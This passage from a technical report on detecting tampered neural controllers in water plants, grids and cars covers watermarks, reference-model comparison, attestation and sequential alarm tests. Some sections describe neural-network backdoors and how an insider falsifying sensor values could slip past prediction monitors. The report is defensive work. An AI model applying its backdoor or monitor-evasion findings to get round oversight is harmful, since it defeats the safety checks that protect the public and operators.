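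### Setting a pass mark

Hoque and colleagues do not say how many keys a network must match to pass. Rouhani and colleagues set the threshold so that a network that labelled the keys at random would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. With 20 keys and two possible labels, this requires 18 matches, or 90 per cent.

Suppose that an unmarked network matches each of ten keys with probability 0.84, independently of the others. It passes if it matches nine or ten:

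chance of passing = 10 × 0.84⁹ × 0.16 + 0.84¹⁰ = 0.333 + 0.175 = 0.508

A ten-key check would miss about half of all replacements. With 100 keys and a match rate of 0.63, a replacement network would average 63 matches and reach the required minimum of 90 only about once in a billion attempts.

The assumption that keys match independently matters a great deal, because a network may give the same answer across a large region of random inputs, so one chance match can make many others likely. With ten keys, a single network can score 80 or 90 per cent but not 83.99, so the published figures are presumably averages over several networks or runs. If unmarked networks average 63 per cent and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points, about one in 160 would pass even with 100 keys. That rate may be good enough for a plant, but it is far higher than one in a billion.

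Two labels also make the pass mark harder to set than in most image tests. A ten-category image classifier that guesses will match only a tenth of the keys, so under Rouhani and colleagues' rule, about eight matches out of 20 are enough to pass. A marked image network can therefore lose more than half of its keys and still pass, whereas the water network can lose only two of 20. Even so, the rule would be too lenient for the water network, because real unmarked networks matched 78 per cent of 20 keys. They would pass 15 per cent of the time, although the rule is meant to let them pass less than once in 1,000.

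### Random keys and real readings

Hoque and colleagues call their keys indistinguishable from real data because both lie between 0 and 1. They describe the random values as Gaussian, or bell-shaped, in one place but give only the range in another, so the exact distribution is unclear.

A shared range is not enough to make two sets of numbers look alike. Half of the conductivity readings lie between 366 and 482 microsiemens per centimetre, according to *Is this water safe to drink?*, a notebook that analyses the dataset. The whole range runs from 181 to 753, so half of the readings occupy

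(482 − 366) / (753 − 181) = 0.20

or a fifth of it. If the keys were spread evenly, only about 20 in 100 would fall in that band, compared with 50 in 100 real rows. The other eight readings make a random row easier still to recognise. The attacker in the paper's own threat model has data similar to the real readings and could make the same comparison.

Making the keys look exactly like real readings would not even be desirable. Under the selection rule, every key's label contradicts the network's earlier answer, so a key that resembled a real reading would teach the network the opposite of what it had learned. For example, a row that the network had rightly judged unfit would be labelled "fit to drink". Each such key would make the network slightly less reliable on the water it tests, which may partly explain why accuracy fell as the number of keys rose.

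Rouhani and colleagues avoid this by choosing keys unlike real data. They run each random image through the trained network and compare its activations with those of the training images. If too many training images produce similar activations, they discard the candidate and try another. With 20 keys chosen this way, none of their three image networks lost accuracy. A plant could do the same with sensor rows, but its keys would be recognisable as unusual.

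This matters mainly if the plant's operator distrusts the host. In that case, the operator should at least send only part of the set in each check, because real readings seldom repeat exactly and identical rows in every check would stand out.

### Surviving one retraining but not another

A robust watermark survives later changes to the model, while a fragile one breaks. Hoque and colleagues need a robust one because they want to check networks that keep learning. This aim conflicts with checking integrity, because keys that survive an engineer's retraining may well survive an intruder's. The engineer might retrain the water network on this winter's readings and the intruder on false ones, but both can use the same program to adjust the same weights.

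The next table gives the chance of passing a 90 per cent mark. The first column is the probability that any one key still gets its planned answer, assuming the keys are independent.

| Chance that each key survives | Network passes with 10 keys | Network passes with 100 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | Almost always |
| 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 80% | 38% | 0.6% |

If each key has a 95 per cent chance of surviving either kind of retraining, the check with 100 keys accepts the engineer's version and the intruder's version equally often, 99 per cent of the time. A stricter pass mark does not help. If the network had to match all 100 keys, each version would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. Adding keys makes the check better at distinguishing a 95 per cent survival rate from an 80 per cent one, but it cannot show who did the retraining.

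Robust watermarks can survive large changes to a network. Rouhani and colleagues retrained their marked image networks for up to 200 passes through the training data and still detected the watermark every time. It also survived the removal of up to 35 per cent of the weights from one network and up to 60 per cent from another. This works well for an owner who wants to recognise a stolen copy, but an integrity check based on the watermark would pass a network that had lost a third of its weights.

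In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compute a watermark from quantities that stay the same when the weights are rearranged or rescaled. On three language models, the watermark also held up well against retraining, pruning and compression, but an integrity check should report nearly all of these changes.

The extreme case is a design in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which runs a signature checker beside the classifier. When an input carries a valid secret signature, the checker replaces the classifier's answer with a planned wrong one. The checker does not use the classifier's weights, so the watermark would still produce the expected secret response even if someone replaced every weight.

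Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, also found that ordinary retraining can wear away watermarks that rely on a key set. Mixing some of the original training data into the new data slowed the loss. When they retrained a network whose watermark had weakened only on the original data, without the keys, the planned answers returned, completely for some types of key. A plant's check could therefore fail and later pass even though nobody had restored the approved weights.

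### Fragile watermarks that a checker reads through queries

A fragile watermark should change whenever anyone trains the model further, whether an engineer or an intruder. Engineers therefore have to renew it after every authorised update, and a failed watermark check between updates suggests an unauthorised change.

Many methods called fragile watermarks do not alter the model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) includes sensitive samples and *PublicCheck* among them, because their inputs and recorded answers play the same role as a key set. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (Gao and Tang, 2024) describes a method that uses pairs of inputs, one on each side of a decision boundary, so that a shift of the boundary in either direction should change at least one answer. Other methods retrain the network. The survey describes one from 2021 that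 uses a second round of training to place the keys close to a boundary, with some loss of accuracy.

Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that random inputs are a poor basis for a fragile watermark. They retrained four image networks on ordinary training data, with very small adjustments, and counted how many answers changed. The answers changed for 50 to 89 per cent of the inputs they had optimised to be fragile, but for only 0 to 15 per cent of the random inputs. On two of the four networks, no answers to random inputs changed. Hoque and colleagues train the network to give particular answers to their random rows, which could make those answers less stable, but nobody has published a comparison. If the answers to only 3 per cent of the keys changed, a check with a 90 per cent pass mark would accept the retrained network.

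Networks that do not sort inputs into categories can also be given fragile responses. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) covers seven networks that output images, and compares a fragile watermark with two robust ones under three kinds of modification. An image is a grid of numbers, so these networks are closer to the dosing network than a classifier is. A dosing network could learn to answer a secret row with exactly 23.7 milligrams per litre, and a small change in the weights might move that answer to 23.5. No experiment on plant data shows how well this would work.

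The survey also describes a semi-fragile watermark, which is broken by a backdoor but not by pruning or light compression. Its designers try to balance keeping the key inputs close to a boundary, where answers change easily, with making them resemble natural images, whose answers are stable. Gao and colleagues note that the right balance is hard to find for different situations. The method also detects changes by their effect on the answers, whether or not anyone authorised them. It would accept a lightly compressed network that nobody had authorised, and it might reject an authorised retraining that changed the answers as much as a backdoor does.

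Hoque and colleagues proved that unusually sensitive queries are also easier for a host to recognise. A checker who can read the weights does not have this problem.

### DeepiSign-G, a fragile watermark in the weights

*DeepiSign-G*, by Abuadbba and colleagues, hides a message in the weights themselves. A secret key determines how the software shuffles the weights into blocks of up to 2,048. The software then applies a Walsh–Hadamard transform, which replaces the weights of a block with the same number of sums and differences, called coefficients. For a block of four weights, the coefficients are

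(a + b + c + d) / 2, (a − b + c − d) / 2, (a + b − c − d) / 2, (a − b − c + d) / 2

The weights 0.03, 0.01, −0.02 and 0.04 give the coefficients 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 and 0.04. If somebody raises the first weight to 0.05, all four coefficients rise by 0.01. Changing one weight therefore changes every coefficient in the block, so the software does not have to hide something in every weight.

To hide a bit, the software turns a coefficient into a whole number and sets one of its four lowest binary digits. For example, 0.03 becomes 300,000, which the software changes to 300,001, making the coefficient 0.0300001. The software then reverses the transform and puts the slightly changed weights back in their places. The hidden bits form a message that can name the supplier and the training data, and that ends with its own hash. To check the network, somebody with the key reads the message and tests whether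 the hash still matches it.

About one coefficient in 100 carries a bit, so a full block holds roughly 20 bits. If an altered weight disturbs the whole block, each bit still has about an even chance of being read correctly. The chance that all 20 are read correctly is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Abuadbba and colleagues added random noise to one ten-millionth of ResNet-18's 11 million weights, or about one weight. The noise corrupted 0.0099 per cent of the hidden bits, or about 11 of 110,000, which is close to the ten expected if half of a block's 20 bits are misread.

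In another test, they retrained a face recogniser to mistake anyone whose photograph carried a small square for a particular actor. After one batch of retraining, the trick worked on only 1.5 per cent of such photographs, but 48.9 per cent of the watermark's hidden bits were already wrong. After five passes through the data, it worked on 79.8 per cent. The network's accuracy was 77.84 per cent both with and without the watermark.

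These results do not quite support the claim that the method detects any modification. The software keeps only about five significant digits of each coefficient. If the largest coefficient in a block is about 0.01, the software rounds to seven decimal places. Changing one weight moves each of the 2,048 coefficients by only 1/45 of the change, so a change smaller than about two millionths will usually disappear in the rounding. Flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit weight near 0.02 changes it by about two billionths, a thousandth of that threshold. Such a flip is almost certainly harmless, but an ordinary hash of the file would detect it. The single-weight test added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is very large for a weight, so it does not show how the method handles small changes.

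The dosing network would also need different settings. It has 4,865 weights, so using one coefficient in 100 would provide space for only 49 bits, and a SHA-256 hash alone needs 256. Engineers could use more of the coefficients or keep the expected message outside the model. If the plant later compressed the network to 8 bits per weight, the rounding would erase the hidden message, which is the intended result when a change has not been approved.

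The advantage of a watermark over a digital signature is that the model carries its own record of where it came from, which could help if a file is found without its manifest. Abuadbba and colleagues prefer watermarks because a signature can be lost and every new version needs its own, but a watermark's secret key can also be lost, and the watermark also needs renewing for every version. For a plant that can read the weights, a signed hash is stricter and takes a fraction of a second. The survey also calls for a better comparison between watermarks of this kind and cryptographic methods, and reports that one earlier scheme missed some changes despite having access to every weight.

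### What a pass and a failure prove

| Check | What the checker must reach | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust key set | Queries | The network probably descends from the marked one | Somebody replaced the network, or retraining wore the watermark away |
| Robust watermark in the weights | Weights | The same | The same |
| Fragile key set | Queries | The answers to these inputs are unchanged | The network changed, or its computer rounds differently |
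| Semi-fragile key set | Queries | No change like the attacks its designers tested | A change with similar effects, authorised or not |
| Fragile watermark in the weights | Weights | No weight has changed by more than the rounding hides | At least one weight changed |
| Signed hash | File or memory | Every bit is as approved | At least one bit changed |

None of these checks covers the normalisation constants unless the queries enter as raw readings or the hash includes the constants.

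A frozen network needs no robust watermark, because every change between updates is unauthorised. The plant can check for changes with a signed hash if it has access to the files, and with fragile queries if it does not. For a network that learns continuously, a long enough robust key set could still reveal that a host had swapped in a completely different model. To find out whether the learning went wrong, the plant would need the log of updates and a limit on how far the outputs may move.

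An engineer should renew a fragile watermark only after reviewing the new version, because automatic renewal has the same weakness as automatic signing.

Before a plant adopts the 2023 scheme, its engineers should run tests to fill the gaps in the published results. They could train several marked and unmarked networks, retrain some of the marked ones on genuine new data and others on false data, and count the matching keys for each. If the counts for the two retrained groups overlap, no pass mark will separate them.

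## Telling tampering from changing data in operation

Test queries and key sets contain only inputs that engineers chose in advance. A working controller also processes real readings, and engineers can check each of its outputs for signs of tampering. But outputs also change when nobody has altered the controller. A demand forecast rises in a cold week, and a coagulant dose can change after rain or when a technician replaces the turbidity meter.

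### Why last month's outputs are a poor guide

In the simplified dosing network, the dose is 10 + w × t, where t is the scaled turbidity and the approved value of w is 40. Suppose t averaged 0.4 last month. The table shows three things that could have happened since.

| Situation | Average t | w | Controller's average dose | Approved network's dose for the same readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 0.4 | 40 | 26 | 26 |
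| Muddier water | 0.6 | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| Altered weight | 0.4 | 60 | 34 | 26 |
| Muddier water and altered weight | 0.6 | 26.7 | 26 | 34 |

An operator who looks only at the controller's doses sees the same rise, from 26 to 34, whether the water got muddier or somebody altered the weight. In the last row, the average dose has not changed, although the plant is underdosing muddy water by 8 milligrams per litre. Collecting more months of doses would not help, because the two causes can have the same effect on them.

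Monitoring the controller's inputs as well as its outputs helps somewhat. If the dose rises while the readings look the same as before, the weather is less likely to be the cause. But this doesn't work when the water is changing, which is when a plant most needs the check.

Drift in the relation between readings and correct doses is even harder to see. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, a 2026 paper on detecting network attacks, points out that such drift can make a model's decisions wrong even when the distribution of its inputs stays the same. If a plant switches to a weaker coagulant, for example, an unaltered network will set doses that are too low, but it should still pass an integrity check.

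### Running the reference model on the same readings

The last column of the table suggests a solution. The plant can send every reading to both the live controller and the reference model and compare the two commands:

difference = live command − reference command

Muddier water changes both commands equally, so the difference stays at zero. The altered weights give differences of +8 and −8. Even a tiny difference would be suspicious on identical hardware and software. If the hardware or software differs, the plant can use the rounding tolerance described earlier.

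The reference model receives readings from the real plant, which the live controller has already influenced. It therefore computes what the approved network would do now, as an integrity check requires, rather than what the water would be like if the approved network had controlled the plant all along.

The comparison covers only what happens between the points where it begins and ends. If both copies receive raw readings and each uses its own normalisation constants, the comparison will expose the misplaced decimal point in the earlier example. If it uses the pump's measured speed instead of the dose in the controller's log, it can also catch altered pump firmware or a false log.

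A second copy of the dosing network needs very little computing power, since the network has only 4,865 weights and computes one dose a minute. Most of the work is in giving both copies exactly the same inputs. If the reference model receives a turbidity reading from one minute later, and the scaled value has risen by 0.05 in that minute, the doses differ by 2 milligrams per litre, a thousand times the 0.002 tolerance suggested earlier. Both copies of a recurrent network must also have the same memory contents, so a single lost reading can make them disagree for an hour.

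Checking a steering network takes more hardware. The network issues 20 commands a second, and comparing all of them requires a second chip of the same type with access to the same camera images. Comparing only every hundredth command would take less computation but leave five seconds between comparisons. In the driving simulations of Zhao and colleagues, the hazard arrived sooner than that on average.

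The comparison works best for a frozen model. If the live controller keeps learning, it moves away from the reference model even when every update is genuine. The plant's operators can then only check that the difference stays within the limit they have set for updates.

Comparing a controller's outputs with those of a reference model will not reveal a backdoor until its trigger appears. If the trigger is a combination of pH and conductivity that occurs on three days a year, the average wait is about four months. The comparison will then reveal the first wrong dose, whereas a fixed set of test queries that never includes the trigger would miss the backdoor. The comparison will reveal nothing if the reference model contains the same backdoor.

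The comparison also misses false sensor readings. If an intruder replays yesterday's turbidity readings, both copies compute yesterday's dose and agree. It also misses tampering if the intruder can alter both copies, so the reference model needs its own computer and its own hash check. CISA and its partners recommend designs that push data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to it. A one-way connection of this kind could carry readings and commands to the reference computer, and an intruder on that computer could not use the connection to reach the pump.

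### Judging a controller by its commands

Behavioural attestation, which compares a controller with a model of how it should behave, is older than neural controllers. It needs no access to the device's memory or firmware, which suits old controllers, but it cannot detect a change that has not yet affected a command.

Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021) tested the attestation method from *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* on a small but real water-treatment plant in Singapore. The plant has six stages, each with its own programmable controller, and a total of 36 sensors and 30 actuators, such as pumps and motorised valves.

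The team translated the six control programs into Python and checked the translations against the real controllers. They changed inputs at random to find which ones affected the commands, then ran each program offline on 90,000 random combinations of the important inputs. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers to predict each controller's commands from these examples. In operation, a cheap separate computer can read the controller's inputs, predict its commands and raise an alarm if the actual commands differ. Training needs no model of the water and no experiments on the running plant.

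To test detection, the team made 20 copies of each program, each with one random change. For each copy, they found 1,000 inputs for which it gave a different command from the original. The network's prediction differed from the altered program's command in all 120,000 cases, so the team counted all 120 alterations as caught.

The test was limited to alterations that change a program's commands fairly often. If an altered program gave the same commands as the original on 5,000 random inputs, the team discarded it. A change that affects one input in 10,000 would have had about a 61 per cent chance of being discarded, so the 120 alterations probably included few that resemble backdoors. The perfect score shows that the networks can detect a wrong command, but not how long an altered program could run in a plant before giving one.

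The team also ran the unaltered plant for about four hours to look for false alarms. For one controller, 23.9 per cent of predictions were wrong because the network had incorrectly learned a single combination of inputs that occurred often in the real plant. Retraining with 100 correct examples of that combination added cut the rate to 0.01 per cent. Random training data carries this risk because an error that is rare among random inputs can be common in practice.

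Chen and colleagues then considered an insider who knows the prediction networks and can falsify the sensor values that reach them. They could alter a prediction in some way in 9.4 per cent of trials with changes of up to 1 per cent. Hiding an altered program is harder because the false prediction has to match the altered command. The insider achieved this match in 0.18 per cent of trials with changes of up to 1 per cent, and in 1.6 per cent with changes of up to 10 per cent. The insider would have to succeed at every check to keep a valve closed for several minutes.

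### Does this carry over to a neural controller?

The result applies only partly to deep-learning controllers, because all six controllers in the experiment ran conventional code. Their commands are choices such as "open" or "closed", so a prediction is either right or wrong. The dosing network outputs a number, which another network can only approximate. If the approximation is accurate to within 1 milligram per litre, the plant has to tolerate differences of that size. In the simplified network, somebody could then lower w from 40 to 39.1 without causing an alarm.

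The random training inputs are also a problem because random rows of nine continuous readings seldom resemble readings from real water, as the earlier calculation showed. A prediction network trained on them would learn mostly about conditions that never occur. Random combinations can cover the inputs to the water plant's programs well because those are mostly alarm levels and on-off states.

Unlike conventional code, a neural controller does not need to be translated to run on another computer, so a utility that has the approved network's weights should run that network as the reference model. A separate prediction network makes sense mainly when the supplier refuses to share the weights. Chen and colleagues value their method partly because the prediction network does not reveal the control code. A supplier of a neural controller might still object, since a sufficiently accurate imitation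 would be almost as valuable as the original.

### Bringing in the physics

Neither a reference model nor a prediction network can show whether the readings are true. That requires a second source of evidence, which the physical process often provides.

*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a paint factory. One controller opens the valves that mix four colours, and another weighs the can being filled. If an intruder alters the valve controller and makes it report normal operation, the other controller's scale still shows that the can is filling at the wrong speed.

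SCADMAN merges the programs of all a plant's controllers into one and simulates it alongside a model of the physical process. At each moment it computes which states are acceptable and compares them with the reported readings and commands. On a real water-treatment testbed, it detected a wide range of attacks without false alarms at its normal thresholds. It runs on a separate computer and requires no changes to the controllers. Its designers assume that this computer is secure and that an intruder cannot take over every controller. Adding a neural controller would mean including the reference model in the simulation, which nobody appears to have tried.

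A dosing plant could get similar evidence from a scale under its coagulant tank. Suppose the plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water an hour and the controller commands a dose of 37 milligrams per litre. The plant should use 37 kilograms of coagulant an hour, so the tank should be 296 kilograms lighter after an eight-hour shift. If the pump had been delivering 12 milligrams per litre, the tank would have lost only 96 kilograms. This check would reveal altered pump firmware even if the controller's log looked perfect. It cannot show whether 37 was the right command, so the plant would still need the reference model.

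A physical check can also decide when to run a more expensive one. In *DuAtt* (2025), Athar, Aman and Sikdar use a simple equation to predict the next state of the process from its present state and the controller's command:

next state = A × present state + B × command + disturbance

For a water tank, the state is the level and the command determines how much water flows in. Engineers estimate A and B from past data. If the measured state differs too much from the prediction, the system checks the relevant parts of the controller's program against the approved version. On real hardware, this approach detected every tested attack on outputs and programs, with up to 37.31 per cent less delay than existing methods.

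In this arrangement, the program check runs only if the physical check detects an anomaly. An alteration with small or delayed physical effects might never trigger the program check, so the plant should still hash the dosing network before every dose.

*PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) uses the physical process to report the result of a memory check. A robot arm can often do some steps of a job in different orders without affecting the product. The controller measures its own program and data in memory, then uses the result to choose an order. Each order produces distinctive sensor readings, so a remote computer can work out whether the memory was as expected. In tests, the method detected attacks, including false sensor readings, with 97 per cent accuracy.

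The amount of information that the order of steps can carry depends on how many orders are possible. Three interchangeable steps have six orders, so an order chosen at random would match the expected one about one time in six. Ten steps have about 3.6 million orders. A robot arm may have enough freedom in how it orders its steps, but a dosing pump that follows a single number has no steps to rearrange. Its controller would have to vary the dose slightly instead, by more than the sensor noise but too little to affect the water.

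More recent work checks the movement itself. *TAT*, by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, combines the timing of a robot arm's movement commands with measurements from its joints to verify that the arm follows its intended path. On an open-source arm, this added at most 2.30 per cent to memory use and 0.14 per cent to running time. The method needs a path set in advance, which a factory robot repeating one task has but a car steering through traffic does not.

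### When only process data are available

If the controller is inside a sealed product and the supplier provides neither the weights nor an imitation of the controller, the utility can only look for unusual patterns in readings and commands. It usually does this with an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it.

Such detectors often perform worse in real plants than in simulations. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 of them on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely took recordings of normal operation and added disturbances that imitate attacks, such as replaying old readings or making small setpoint changes that look like an operator's. The test limited each detector to false alarms on 0.1 per cent of checks.

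The most relevant disturbances move values away from their usual levels but keep them within the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm misses them. On the simulator, classical statistical methods detected every such disturbance for six of the seven types, and neural detectors caught at least 89 per cent for two types. On the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst. The detectors ranked similarly in both places, so a utility could use a simulator to choose a detector, but it has to measure the detection rate on its own plant.

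These were changes to readings and commands, not to a neural controller. An anomaly detector also does not identify the cause of what it flags. An altered weight, a failing pump and an unusual storm may all look abnormal.

Normal operation also changes, so a detector goes out of date. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, name this drift and high false alarm rates among the main obstacles to using learned detectors in industrial control. Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, address drift with a detector that keeps learning. It caught 89 of 103 attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a real robot workstation, or about 86 per cent in each case. Such a detector is itself a changing model, so the plant's operators have to decide which of its updates to accept.

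The detector's training data may also be contaminated from the start. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns that attack samples mixed into supposedly normal data can weaken a detector's boundary between normal and abnormal. If somebody altered the dosing network in March and the utility trained its detector on April data, the detector would learn the altered doses as normal. A reference model from before March would not have this problem.

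### How many false alarms to expect

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low. At one check per second, it means

86,400 × 0.001 = 86 false alarms a day

CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If a detector checks a plant's controller once a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and somebody alters the controller once in ten years, the plant will get about 315,000 false alarms for each real alteration. To get only one false alarm a month, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2.6 million checks.

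In the water-plant experiment, the prediction network had a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent for one of the six controllers. With one check per second, that would be about 350 false alarms a day. Even the rate after the repair, 0.01 per cent, would give nearly nine a day.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than it would if checks were independent, because sensor readings a second apart are nearly the same and a false alarm tends to last. With independent checks, two consecutive false alarms would occur about once in a million pairs, or once every 12 days. Suppose instead that the quantity being checked follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.99 from one second to the next. After one false alarm, the next check then also fails about 80 per cent of the time. The 86 daily false alarms arrive in about 16 bursts, most of which contain at least two alarms.

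Correlation also makes a day of data much less informative than its length suggests. If the correlation falls by the same factor with each further second (0.99, then 0.99², and so on), the average of n readings is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n × (1 − 0.99) / (1 + 0.99) = 86,400 × 0.01 / 1.99 ≈ 430

This matters when engineers set limits for a daily average. Suppose the difference between the commanded dose and the dose inferred from a flow meter has a standard deviation of 2 milligrams per litre. If they treat the 86,400 readings as independent, they get a standard error of 2/√86,400, or about 0.007. The correct value is 2/√430, or about 0.1. A daily average off by 0.1 would then look like overwhelming evidence of tampering, although an unaltered plant produces an error at least that large about one day in three.

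Comparing the controller with a reference model on identical hardware avoids most of this trouble, because an unaltered controller's outputs match the reference exactly, however strongly the readings are correlated. The calculations matter for activation monitoring and for checks that rely on prediction, physics or learned patterns.

### A test that accumulates evidence

A single failed check is weak evidence, but several failures within a few hours are stronger evidence. A sequential test adds up the evidence as it arrives and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a family of such tests that need few assumptions about how the data are distributed. The version below uses pass/fail results.

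The plant first has to deal with the correlation between readings. Readings one second apart have a correlation of 0.99, but for readings ten minutes apart it falls to 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002, so the plant can run one check every ten minutes and treat the 144 daily results as nearly independent. This is simple but discards some information. Other methods keep more of the data by modelling how each value depends on the previous ones, and *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) mentions several.

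Suppose an unaltered controller fails at most 1 per cent of these checks, whatever happened before, and the plant wants to detect alterations that raise this to about 20 per cent. Each result then gets a factor equal to its probability after the alteration divided by its probability before:

failure: 0.20 / 0.01 = 20

pass: 0.80 / 0.99 = 0.81

The test keeps a running score, which starts at 1, and multiplies it by the factor after every check. If the score falls below 1, the test resets it to 1 before the next multiplication, so that months of good results cannot hide a new alteration. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4,320, the number of ten-minute checks in 30 days.

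| Results | Score after each check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, fail | 20, 400, 8,000 | Alarm at the third check |
| Fail, pass, fail, pass, fail | 20, 16, 323, 261, 5,224 | Alarm at the fifth check |
| Fail, then only passes | 20, 16, 13, 11 and so on | Back below 1 after 15 passes |

The threshold of 4,320 guarantees that false alarms are at least 30 days apart on average. While the controller is unaltered, the factor averages at most 1, because 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.81 = 1. Multiplying the score by this factor therefore does not increase it on average, and restarting the score can add at most 1 per check. The score thus takes at least 4,320 checks, or 30 days, on average to reach the threshold. In practice, the time between false alarms is usually longer.

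If an alteration raises the failure rate to 20 per cent, the alarm takes three to four hours on average. This is too slow for steering but may be acceptable for a dose that is slightly too low. A failure rate of 5 per cent would take much longer to detect, because the test's factors do not fit that rate well. The plant can run several versions of the test with different target rates and average their scores. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average keeps the same guarantee.

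Plant operators may prefer to limit the chance of even one false alarm, however long the test runs. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) offers such a guarantee for detecting changes in a data stream. With this kind of guarantee, detection usually gets slower the later a change occurs. Since a controller may run for 15 years before anyone alters it, it seems reasonable to accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for a quick response.

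The same paper describes a problem with tests that compare new data with everything seen so far. After a change, the new data join the comparison set, so later readings begin to look normal. A fixed comparison set avoids this, but one from summer will cause false alarms in winter, so a plant needs a set for each season, approved in the same way as the model.

The test cannot distinguish tampering from a storm at any threshold. If a storm raises the failure rate of an unaltered controller from 1 to 20 per cent, the 30-day guarantee no longer applies and the alarm will sound within hours. *WATCH* (2025) describes monitoring that adapts to mild changes in the data, reacts quickly to harmful ones and tries to identify the cause. Adapting is sensible when monitoring accuracy but risky when checking integrity, because the effects of gradual tampering may look like a mild change in the data. Comparing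 the live controller with the reference model on the readings that set off the alarm would show much faster whether the controller had been altered.

### When measurements go missing

An intruder may be able to weaken these checks just by blocking readings, without falsifying any. In the 39-junction test grid described earlier, 46 flow readings obey eight independent physical laws. If an intruder blocks eight well-chosen readings, the remaining 38 fit some possible state of the grid whatever their values, so they always pass the test for bad data.

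*AdaptoNet* (Elias, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking voltage measurements affects a neural network that uses them to detect power-line outages. The tests used simulations of four standard grids with 30 to 118 junctions. Each attack blocked the measurements from a tenth of the junctions, all close together, and disconnected a line in the same area. The network received zeros in place of the missing values.

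Blocking the measurements closest to the outage cut the network's F1 score from between 89 and 99 per cent to below 12 per cent, and to 0.6 per cent on the largest grid. F1 is high only if the network finds most outages and raises few false alarms. The network had never learned to tell a missing voltage from a voltage of zero.

The repair adds a list that marks each measurement as present or missing. One network is trained on complete data, and its weights are then frozen. A second network learns from examples with blocked regions, using both the measurements and the list, and a final layer combines the two networks' outputs. Freezing the first network preserves what it learned about the grid while the second learns to correct for the gaps.

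| Share of junctions blocked | F1 after the repair | Missed outages | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87–93% | 3–12% | 8–16% |
| 20% | 81–87% | 7–14% | 10–26% |

The ranges cover the averages for the four grids, but some regions did much worse. In one region, where neighbouring lines produce nearly identical patterns, F1 was only about 52 per cent. A detection took less than 2 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

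Results in operation would probably be lower, because Elias and colleagues assumed that the operator knows which region is blocked, trained a separate second network for each region, and chose the best alarm threshold for each one. Operators can usually see which reports have stopped arriving, but they would not know which values were false or replayed unless another check had caught them. The separate networks would also give the plant many more files to sign and check.

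*AdaptoNet* detects outages rather than altered controllers, but a behavioural check that relies on sensor data could fail for the same reason. A comparison with the reference model is less vulnerable, provided that both copies receive the same substitutes for missing sensor values. If the live controller gets zeros and the reference model gets the last known readings, they will disagree even if neither has been altered. Giving both zeros avoids this disagreement, but the command they produce may be very poor.

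The sequential test also needs a rule for missing data. If it skipped those checks, an intruder could keep the score from rising by blocking the measurements whenever a check was about to fail. It is safer to count an unexpected gap as a failure and to include ordinary communication faults when estimating the normal failure rate. If these faults spoil 2 per cent of checks in a typical month and another 1 per cent fail for other reasons, operators should design the test for a normal failure rate of 3 per cent.

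## Acting when a check fails

If staff switch off a controller when a check fails, something else has to take control, because the car, grid or reactor keeps going without it. The replacement has to bring the process to a safe state, one in which it can stay without harming people or equipment.

### Safe states and the time to reach them

CISA and its partners leave the details to each sector, which has its own safe states and procedures. The entries below are rough inferences.

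| Process | If the controller just stops | Possible safe state | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Nobody is steering | Stationary, out of traffic if possible | Seconds |
| Grid under load | Customers keep drawing power, so supply and demand drift apart | Still running, under conventional controls and with extra reserve | Seconds for generator control, hours for a forecast |
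| Reactor that produces heat | The cooling valve stays where it was while the reaction continues | Feed shut off, cooling fully on | Minutes or less, depending on the reaction |
| Coagulant dosing | The pump stops or repeats its last dose | A dose from a laboratory test or a table | Minutes to hours |

For cars, UN Regulation 157 gives exact times. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, and covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour. If such a system detects a failure, it must immediately ask the driver to take over, and it keeps driving in the meantime. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request, and should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres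 per hour, or 36.1 metres per second, that means

distance before braking = 36.1 × 10 = 361 m

braking distance = 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 m

The car therefore needs at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop, and the faulty system drives for the first ten seconds. Ten seconds is too long to leave an altered steering network in control, since such a network caused a hazard within 3.6 seconds on average in Zhao and colleagues' simulations. The regulation lets a car start the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, and the manufacturer must declare which failures are severe. A failed check of the steering weights should probably count as severe, and a separate controller should do the braking.

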